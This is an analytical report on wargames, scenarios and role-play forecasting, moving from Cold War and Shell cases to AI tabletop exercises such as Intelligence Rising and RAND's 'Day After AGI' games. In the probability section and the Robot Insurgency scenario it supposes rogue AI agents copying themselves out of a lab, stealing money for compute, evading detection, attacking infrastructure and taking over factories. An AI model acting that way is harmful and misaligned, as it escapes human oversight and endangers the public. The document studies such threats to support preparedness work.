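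Some players lost confidence in bombing, including John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under secretary of state. Ball asked his superior in writing why the government was still considering it. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, objected that the games gave air power too little weight. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they put too much emphasis on human emotions and too little on calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson, but Robert Johnson, the official who ran the study that included Wheeler's game, believed that the president had probably read them. The United States began sustained bombing in early 1965, and Saigon fell ten years later.

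LeMay's point was stronger than the outcome of the war suggests. Under free adjudication, bombing failed in the game because the players and umpires thought it would. No game of that kind can measure how much damage a country will bear. The game was valuable because an American general had to look at the bombing from Hanoi's side, and he saw no reason to surrender.

A game that exposes a bad plan is much easier to set aside when nobody has another plan. Officials went ahead despite the warning partly because Robert Johnson's committee had no better strategy to offer. They also thought that a negotiated settlement would soon lead to a Communist takeover, which they were unwilling to accept.

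### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined real troops with computer simulation to test new ideas about high-technology war. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team against the American blue team. As Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* explains, he knew that red could not compete with blue's technology. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which blue could not intercept, and attacked with missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

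The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what red could do afterwards. Restarting was reasonable, since thousands of people had gathered for an exercise that was due to last weeks. The restrictions are harder to defend, because the exercise was supposed to test blue's ideas. The command's review acknowledged that it had limited free play so that blue would win. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that the command's credibility never recovered. Anderson had served on the red team, so he is not neutral, but the command agreed with him on the main point.

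### Shell and the oil shock

In 1965 the oil company Shell adopted a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed the business would keep growing as before. Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's scenarios instead. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that the first attempt combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and French oil policy, into four possible futures. These were little help in making decisions because they showed only that the future was uncertain, which managers already knew.

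Wack's team made progress by separating what was uncertain from what had become inevitable. He compares this to forecasting high water on the Ganges. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper river, high water will reach the foothills within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. In the oil market, the planners asked what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, and it would then prefer higher prices to higher output. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack writes. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump as much as the oil companies expected.

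In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers one group of scenarios in which the oil supply broke down in 1975, and a second group in which it did not. The second group was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. One of these scenarios needed three miracles. Explorers would have to find vast reserves in every region at once, producing countries would have to exhaust their oil for money they could not use, and a system with no spare capacity would have to avoid any interruption from war or accident. The managers were impressed, but no more than a third of Shell's main decision-making centres acted on the scenarios. By 1973 the planners treated a disruption as certain but did not know when it would come. Wack admits that the Arab oil embargo, which began that October, convinced those who were still in doubt.

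Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked at Shell and interviewed almost every surviving member of its scenario team, found no solid example of the company anticipating events better than its rivals. They call the 1970s story, often repeated by business writers, that Shell foresaw the oil shock "mythology". Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973 and two more nine months later, and a set that large will often contain something close to what happens. Kuiken (2014) shows in *Caught in Transition* that British officials also understood before 1973 how the oil industry was about to change, but could not produce a new policy.

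Shell was also trying to influence the future it described. It presented its scenarios to the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and *Ghost in a Shell*, a history of the method, treats them as narratives that partly changed how people saw the future of oil. Because Shell had a stake in that future, its scenarios were also arguments, and the governments had reason to treat them that way.

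Wack's claim for the scenarios is more modest than the legend. He thinks they gave managers from Finland to New Zealand a shared picture of the crisis, so that each could respond without waiting for instructions. That is plausible, but Shell's leaders largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, so the habit of using them did not continue on its own. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reviews fifty years of such work at Shell and elsewhere. He assumes that nobody can foresee the future with certainty, and values scenarios for revealing opportunities and obstacles.

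### Uses other than forecasting

Most of the benefits that strategists have had from wargames and scenarios do not depend on accurate forecasts of how likely an event is.

Wargames have let strategists practice making decisions. A player who spoke to WGBH learned that speed often mattered more than numbers. An American platoon could achieve a lot in a confrontation with Soviet forces if it arrived within 24 hours. After that the Americans needed a company, and after 72 hours an even larger force.

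A game can expose an assumption that everyone has made without noticing. In one game, American, British, French and German officials tested a new procedure that divided a crisis into three stages, with agreed decisions for each. After two and a half days, the players concluded that they were still arguing, but about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. The procedure's designers had assumed that governments would agree on the facts. Anyone who plans to tie a response to a warning sign should expect the same dispute.

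Players in other games have discovered that something was missing. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a forum post that collects examples from military teaching, describes students fighting wars over Taiwan, Korea and Poland at the same time. The blue side found that it needed someone to coordinate all three, so it added a player for that role, which the organisers had left out. Newport's case for carriers and landing forces developed similarly, as players who had to cross the Pacific on paper found out what the crossing required.

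Finally, players learn how a situation looks to the people making decisions in it. The same post quotes a war college teacher whose students replayed the war between Athens and Sparta. Four of the five Athenian teams attacked Syracuse, although they all knew the real attack had ended in disaster. They had noticed that Persia might cut off Athens' wheat from the Black Sea, and there was plenty near Syracuse. A student who has talked himself into the expedition is better able to recognise a similar temptation later than one who has only read that it was foolish.

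### What a planner would never think of

In a 1987 essay quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2020), Schelling explained that a game can produce something careful analysis cannot, because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him".

An independent opposing team can find some of the dangers a planner misses. Its members have their own ideas and want to win, so they look for weak points in the planner's defences. Suppose the planner and the person playing the enemy each have a 70 per cent chance of thinking of a particular danger. If they think independently, the chance that both miss it is 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the planner alone. If they had the same training and overlook the same things, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

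Van Riper was a useful opponent because he did not think like the blue team. The officials in the Berlin games were less useful in this respect. The control team fed them false information to provoke aggressive moves, but this rarely worked. The player interviewed by WGBH thought that senior American officials could not bring themselves to be reckless even in a game, and that they expected the same caution from the Soviets. Those games were therefore better evidence about Washington than about Moscow. American officers playing Japan may also have failed to think like their opponent. They were free to order suicide attacks like those of the kamikaze, but if Nimitz remembered correctly, none of them did.

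### How unwelcome results disappear

A good opposing team is no use if the organisers cancel what it achieves. They did this at Millennium Challenge and may have done it in Japan's wargames before Midway. It is hard to tell a corrupt ruling from a sensible correction, because dice sometimes give absurd results. Organisers could make the difference clearer by stating before play which results would lead them to change the plan, and by recording every ruling they overturn.

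Sponsors can also influence a game by choosing the question and the players beforehand and deciding who hears about it afterwards. In the 1890s the Naval War College was short of money and influence, and its president publicised the wargames to journalists and invited the secretary of the navy to watch. That gave the college a reason to tell impressive stories about the games, though it did not make the games worse. In 1985 Robert Johnson complained that Washington still had no way to make policymakers take such exercises seriously when the conclusions did not suit them.

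Selective memory also distorts the record. Historians write about the Sigma games because the Vietnam War went badly, and about the Newport games because the Navy won in the Pacific. Few people have reason to write about a game that warned of a disaster that never came. The famous cases therefore cannot show how often these methods are right, because that would require counting the misses as well as the hits.

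The opponent in each of these cases was human and already existed. Wheeler could ask himself what he would do in Hanoi's position, and Wack could reason as an Iranian minister because he understood what money and oil meant to a government. Nobody can put themselves in a rogue AI's place like this, so a player's moves are weak evidence of what a real system would do. The game can still test the human side. If the players discover that nobody in the room has the authority to shut down a data centre, or that it takes two days to find the person who does, that finding is valid however poorly someone played the AI.

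## How accurate are these methods when they are tested?

Testing how often wargames and similar methods are right requires conflicts that have already ended and forecasters who don't know how they ended. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used such cases to compare game theorists with role-players and with people who simply gave their opinion. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, had heard about a role-play at an electricity company, Contact Energy, in which executives acted as the managers of rival generators in a new market. The executives behaved so differently from what they thought sensible that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

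### Disguised conflicts

Green used six real conflicts, most of them with the names changed. In one, Dutch artists demanded financial support from their government, and in another, American football players wanted a fixed share of the league's revenue. The forecasters read a description that stopped before the outcome, then picked the most likely decision from a short list.

People using unaided judgement, most of them students, made 207 forecasts. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 of them made 99 forecasts. Another 933 people, again mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups and produced 158 forecasts, with each group's decision counted as one. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The other four had to accept the mediator if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Eighteen of the 22 groups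 reached or chose the real parties' settlement.

On average, people using unaided judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent and role-players 64 per cent. Random guessing would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

The game theorists did better than unaided judgement only because of one case, in which the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its products. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for role-players. The role-play left out the consumers on the other side of the conflict, so the board had nobody to negotiate with. When J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, recalculated the results without that case in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), game theorists scored 28 per cent, no better than chance, and role-players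 61 per cent.

Some game theorists objected that Green had chosen the wrong kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore left out the drug company and added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had written about: a dispute over an employee's pay grade, a telecommunications takeover, and a 1975 confrontation in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts.

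| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' revenue share | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecommunications takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
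| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players beat game theorists in all eight cases. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be one half to the eighth power, or about 0.4 per cent. Most people would not have expected this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others to guess how accurate each method was. The median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for student role-players.

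Running several role-plays of the same conflict improved the forecasts further. The groups' most common decision was right in seven of the eight cases, including the takeover, where only four groups in ten chose it. Pooling helped the game theorists much less, and their most common answer was right in three cases. In the steel case, 56 per cent of them said the company would buy no new plants, but it bought two.

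### What the experiments leave open

Green tested game theorists, which is not quite the same as testing game theory, and he found no sign that they had built formal models. Five economics students rated how far the game theorists had applied game theory in explaining their forecasts, and the average was 2.2 on a scale from zero to ten. The game theorists were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each case, but Green argues that they had reason to use whatever they thought would help, because they knew what he was testing and that he would publish their names. Spending longer on a case made no difference to accuracy, and neither did experience. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38 per cent of the time, and the rest 29 per cent.

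A list of possible decisions also helped the forecasters. In most cases, somebody compiled the list after the conflict was over, so it always included the true outcome or something close to it. A planner facing a live crisis has to write the list without knowing the outcome, and if the list leaves it out, every forecast will be wrong.

Green also says that eight conflicts is a small number, and the researchers were not detached. Armstrong and colleagues had collected most of the results for four of the original six cases. With the editor's permission, Armstrong had told Green before the review that the journal would accept the paper if he responded reasonably to the referees. Armstrong thinks the design favoured game theory, because the game theorists had volunteered while many role-players were students in a class who might not have taken the task seriously. He still asked for someone with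 more faith in game theory to repeat the work. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) answered other commentators and said that none of their concerns threatened his conclusion.

Role-play's lead is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. But they do make the exact figure of 62 per cent less reliable, and it would be unwise to expect the same accuracy in a very different kind of conflict.

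### Why acting might beat thinking

People often advise negotiators to put themselves in the other side's position. Green and Armstrong tested that advice in *Role Thinking* (2011) by asking forecasters to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time, and second-year university students were right 33 per cent of the time. Guessing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Groups of novices who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

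So the benefit of role-play seems to come from the interaction. Someone thinking alone has to supply every party's replies. A dispute of only four moves, with three plausible choices at each, can take 81 courses. A single forecaster will follow one or two of them, and will probably pick the replies that seem reasonable to an outsider. In a role-play, each reply comes from a person who is annoyed, wants to win and doesn't know what the other side is thinking. Ten groups will follow up to ten courses, and the decisions that many courses lead to will turn up most often.

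Role-players may also reproduce the biases of the real parties. Green cites an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which everyone read the same material about a legal dispute. People who expected to act for the complainant estimated a fair judgement differently from those who expected to act for the defendant. A neutral expert who works out the fair settlement can therefore fail to foresee that neither side will see it as fair. This explanation fits the results, but these studies did not vary the emotions, the number of exchanges or the players' loyalty one at a time to find out which matters.

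Role-play can also reveal a serious risk even when it produces a different outcome more often. Armstrong describes a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal, in which the parties cancelled the contract. Unaided judges had put the chance of this at 12 per cent. It happened in 42 per cent of the role-plays, so the most common forecast was still an agreement, but the higher figure would have justified precautions.

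### How scenarios change people's estimates

A written scenario has no second player who can change the course of events. Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, because imagining several futures should make people less attached to the one they expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on the political experts whose forecasts he studied for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, and *Mind Wide Open*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on the blog Bet On It, describes the results.

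Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should if exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that never happened, so the exercise made them less accurate. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors, because they could think of a plausible route to almost any outcome.

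Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent is an easy way to correct part of the error. If an expert gives a break-up 50 per cent and all the outcomes add up to 158 per cent, dividing by 1.58 lowers the break-up to about 32 per cent. But rescaling doesn't remove the distortion if some stories were more vivid than others and their probabilities rose by more. It also works only for outcomes that exclude one another. An AI-assisted cyberattack and a theft of model weights could both happen in the same year, so their probabilities don't have to add up to any fixed total.

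A single detailed story can mislead people too. In the best-known of the experiments that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. Eighty-five per cent thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

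They found it among professional forecasters as well. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent, although the second event could not happen without the first. The invasion made the break easier to believe by giving people a reason for it.

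Some critics think that the Linda result partly reflects how people read the question, since "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" can suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. That reading can't explain the result at the congress, where nobody saw both versions. But fewer people make the error when they count cases. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, about heart attacks, 65 per cent of people made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

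A scenario probably won't happen, even if each of its steps is likely, when it has enough of them. Suppose an AI agent copies itself out of a laboratory, rents computers with stolen money, stays unnoticed for a month, gets into a power company's network and causes a week-long blackout. If each of these five steps has a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent. Each step would need to be about 87 per cent likely for the scenario to have an even chance. The chance of a week-long blackout from any cause is higher than 17 per cent, because other scenarios also lead to one.

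Scenarios remain useful for testing plans, but planners with a limited budget have to choose which ones to fund, and they usually choose just after spending a day imagining them. They could limit the exercise's influence on their judgment by writing down their estimates before it begins.

### Wargames as experiments

If one wargame ends in escalation, it is hard to tell whether the situation, the players or the dice caused the escalation. Some political scientists therefore run the same game many times, changing only one or two features between versions. They assign teams to the versions, ideally at random, and compare the teams' decisions.

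*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on wargames with 580 players. Teams acted as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a similar weakness. The games gave little support to many strategists' fear that leaders who doubted their own system would launch early, before they lost the ability to do so. Teams with a cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because they trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Teams that knew about a weakness in their own system were more inclined to automate the decision to launch or to pass it down to commanders.

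The method needs many people because each team decides as a group and counts as one observation, however many players it has. Suppose teams escalate 30 per cent of the time in one version and 60 per cent in the other. Researchers would need about 42 teams for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large a difference by the usual statistical standard. With five players to a team, that is about 420 people for a single comparison.

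Even a well-run experiment of this kind tests a narrower question than Green's. It can show that a cyber weapon changed what players did, but there is no real nuclear crisis to compare their decisions with.

Senior officials are few and busy, so organisers often have to choose between having experienced players and running enough games. For prediction, the evidence favours more games. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, reports 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by novices for eight conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. However, these people made forecasts without acting out the conflicts, and expertise may matter more in play. Green once had two groups of professional negotiators, managers and mediators act out the nurses' dispute. They argued for an hour and a half without settling, whereas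 most student groups finished within an hour. When asked what would have happened next, both professional groups picked the right answer. Two groups are weak evidence, but they suggest that professionals may be more necessary for learning how a negotiation would unfold than for predicting its outcome. A game meant to test whether a ministry's procedures work needs people who know the procedures.

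### Forecasts about AI

Planners also depend on forecasts of how quickly AI will improve, because the pace determines how long they have to prepare. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held a forecasting tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. It checked the short-term answers in 2025. The specialists had given an average probability of about 25 per cent to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests of ability, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The specialists had given an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

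The institute has since found the same tendency in a newer panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent test results that the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. The errors are not independent, because one wrong assumption about the pace of language models would make a forecaster's estimates too low on every test. But they are all in the same direction, so anyone who plans around the median expert's date should also consider what would happen if that date proved several years too late.

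Longer forecasts are harder to check and probably worse. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says that experts forecasting five years ahead hardly did better than chance or a simple extrapolation of past trends. Some forecasts can't be checked yet. For example, the median expert in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AGI in 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century.

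AI systems now make forecasts too, and the institute compares them with people's on ForecastBench, a running set of questions about events that have not happened yet. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, and the institute projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the gap may already have closed. Models that match superforecasters would make good forecasts cheaper. But most of the test questions concern things with a long record, such as prices, elections and conflicts between states, while neither models nor people have a past war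 with an AI to learn from.

### Predicting an AI by role-play

In all of Green's experiments, people played other people. A student playing an Iraqi minister has never governed, but she knows how it feels to be threatened and to fear looking weak. In *Role playing*, Armstrong (2001) advises organisers to choose players somewhat similar to the people they represent, and finds the method most effective when two parties in conflict are responding to large changes. Green's students seem to have been similar enough. In the steel case, the groups in which he gave the leading roles to natural leaders and people who were good with numbers did about as well as the others.

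Planners can therefore take some encouragement from this record when preparing for a conflict between states over AI. Nine of the ten student groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, though this was only one international crisis and did not involve AI.

None of these experiments tested predictions of an AI's behavior, and no comparable test appears to have done so. Running more games wouldn't make up for the players' inability to put themselves in a rogue AI's place. If every player wrongly assumes that the AI will bargain to avoid being shut down, a hundred groups will reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like evidence that it is right.

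Researchers could find out how serious the problem is with today's systems. They could take a recorded incident in which an AI agent did something its developers hadn't intended, hide the ending, and have some people play the agent and others its supervisors. If the groups matched the agent's actual behavior more often than chance would predict, role-play would have some value for systems like that one. The test would have to be repeated as models changed, and it still wouldn't show whether people can stand in for an AI much more capable than themselves.

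## What has been learned from tabletop games about AGI?

The students in Green's experiments acted out disputes whose outcomes he already knew. Since 2017, researchers have used similar role-play for disputes over AI systems that nobody has built, so they cannot check the results against real events. How much they can learn from these games depends on how the designers represent the AI, who plays the other parts and who decides the effects of each move.

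### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began as an unstructured role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, who turned it into a tabletop game two years later. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe what three of them learned from running 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 included people who worked on AI development or policy or were training to do so.

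Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, usually the United States, China and a company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team can take two actions of its own invention, such as a blockade or a new law, and it divides its researchers, data and computing power among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. Each team has a budget and scores for military power, cyber power and "soft" power, meaning influence without force.

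In the game, AI progress follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries lead to which others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either an AGI that pursues goals or a broad set of AI services that together match its abilities. A team wins if it deploys one of these safely, or if it keeps one of its scores three points above everyone else's for a full turn. Everybody loses if a deployed system proves unsafe or a shared measure of global stability falls to zero.

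The facilitator decides the results of the actions players invent, often using dice. Nobody plays the AI. When a team deploys its most advanced system, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. The game therefore represents the AI's goals only as a chance of disaster. Several teams often reached the top level on the last turn, and each then rolled separately. One unsafe system was enough to make the ending bad. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent with two systems and 51 per cent with three.

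Many of the games followed a similar course. Teams stole AI secrets from each other in nearly all of them, and a team that had neglected security could find near the end that a rival had its research. American companies usually sided with their government but often deceived it. The players running the Chinese company tended to sit and plan with the Chinese government without being told to. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system, following the reasoning behind preventive war. In about a third of the later games, China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where the American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, and the moderator announced that an invasion had become more likely.

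Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare and fragile. After players signed one, the facilitator could ask each team in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. Teams that paused before building AGI often reached a better ending. But no team that was ready to deploy its most advanced system held back because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players had come because they worried about AI.

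A run of 43 games without a delay would be unlikely if more than about 7 per cent of such games produced one. That figure applies only to players like these under these rules. A team won by deploying a system, the game was about to end, and the players would not have to live with the consequences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum, so one team's gain is another's loss. Executives at a real company would face similar pressure from rivals, but they would also have families to consider, lawyers to consult and more than ten minutes to decide.

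Players' accounts of one game show how much the outcome can depend on a detail. The American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement among all four teams to stop most work on more capable AI. China's player signed while secretly building up cyber power, because he expected the other players, who had joined the game through an AI safety programme, to be trusting. Then Alphabet's player openly began research towards AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China ended up dominating the world. Alphabet's player had meant to do the research in secret but had not understood how secret actions worked. Misunderstandings also start real crises, but this one was about the rules of the game.

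Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) says the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. That overstates the evidence. The designers set out to simulate a race, rewarded the winner and made governments slow unless the players took the initiative, so races were likely from the start. The players shaped how the races unfolded, such as through last-minute thefts and the habit of dividing into national blocs.

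The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to unsettle the players. By 2024, actual progress was closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. They had not foreseen how much small companies would contribute.

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it. They regularly compared experiences, so their impressions are not independent. They had completed reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people are already concerned about AI, and most of the others involved young, well-educated and affluent people in Europe and North America. These players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This portrayal is evidence of the players' views of China, and it made the facilitators more willing to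 accept a Chinese victory in the race if Western states kept their autonomy.

### Tsunami

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game RAND built about national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. In the game, AGI is a technology as capable as people in most or all fields. Tsunami explores how its arrival affects relations between states, and so deals with the first of the two kinds of conflict. Players practise a political process that lasts longer than a single emergency, in which a leader may have to deal with a rival abroad and resistance at home at the same time.

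### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND's "Day After AGI" games can be played in two hours. They have two turns and usually 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the usual version, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss what is happening and recommend a response. In the second turn, they receive further news, usually bad, and reconsider. Some groups then ask what could have prevented the crisis.

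Rich Girven of RAND reported that his team had run 52 such games with nine scenarios in about a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. That averages 13 or 14 people per two-hour game. The number of games has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The scenarios below have the most detailed published results.

| Scenario | Games | The first news | How the crisis develops |
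|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months | An American company claims to have AGI and asks Washington for help |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system shuts American intelligence out of Chinese networks | Cyberattacks hit American industry and Taiwan, with no clear culprit |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles | The attackers prove to be AI agents that nobody controls |
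| Societal Warfare | 7 | A Chinese information campaign exploits American anger about AI | Attackers physically damage AI infrastructure |

The designers of a "Day After" game write both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in the first doesn't change the basic course of the second. Nobody plays China or the AI. This makes the format easy to repeat, but it removes the need to deal with another person who wants something different, which seems to have made Green's role-plays accurate. A group's advice is therefore weak evidence of how a crisis would end, even if real officials would give the same advice on the first day.

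*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players disagreed about how much a country would gain by having AGI first. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted to move quickly, bypass normal government procedures and hold China back, even at some risk of a military crisis. Others were more worried about the danger to humanity and were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players also defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had.

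None of the players could check whether the American company had AGI, or whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself. Without that ability, officials would have to rely on the company, which had just asked for public support and had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs faults in software. American spies had been using those faults to get into Chinese networks, and they begin to lose access. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on RAND's results, reports that many players in the six sessions were ready to escalate. Players proposed sabotaging the Chinese system, stealing it, or using the remaining access before it was gone, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it".

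In this scenario, China first uses its AI system to fix its own software. The players still saw this as a lasting shift in power, because the same system could presumably find flaws in American networks. They saw a reason to attack early, as Fearon's model predicts for a state whose position is about to worsen. But the scenario was written so that the time to act was running out, and nobody played China, so a player who proposed sabotage didn't have to face a Chinese team deciding how to retaliate. The games show that experienced people find such an attack tempting, but not how often a government would carry one out.

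Robot Insurgency is the scenario closest to a conflict with a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players first had to advise the president without knowing who had attacked, and that their advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while also asking for its close cooperation.

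Players in all four games therefore wanted faster ways to identify an attacker. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of power and water systems, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

A week later in game time, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories around the world. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. Players proposed responses ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They didn't know whether the government could shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them, or which companies it would have to call. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised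 the telephone and computer networks that officials would use to coordinate the response. In two games, players argued over whether the public should destroy dangerous machines, because some feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

The AI had no known motives, so the designers did not have to imagine its goals, but players could not test an offer or a threat. Players asked for research into how a rogue AI might think and how to communicate with it. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, so the two governments could coordinate their response to a rogue AI.

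Of the 50 players in the four games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. An analyst may say that no shutdown plan exists simply because she has never seen one. The complaint is more credible in the fourth game, where all 11 players were current or former officials, though even they would know only part of what the government had prepared.

### Other crises and other governments

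The "Day After" format has also produced findings on less dramatic problems. Players in Societal Warfare thought hostile propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. RAND also reports that state and local officials might face the first effects of such a campaign without clear information from Washington. The proposals on biology in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include better early warning of disease and closer monitoring of the spread of dangerous capabilities. These would also be useful against a natural epidemic or a human attacker.

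Officials outside the United States have begun to play too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. At each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. By playing, officials can find out which questions their own government can't answer, which they couldn't learn from a game played by Americans in Washington.

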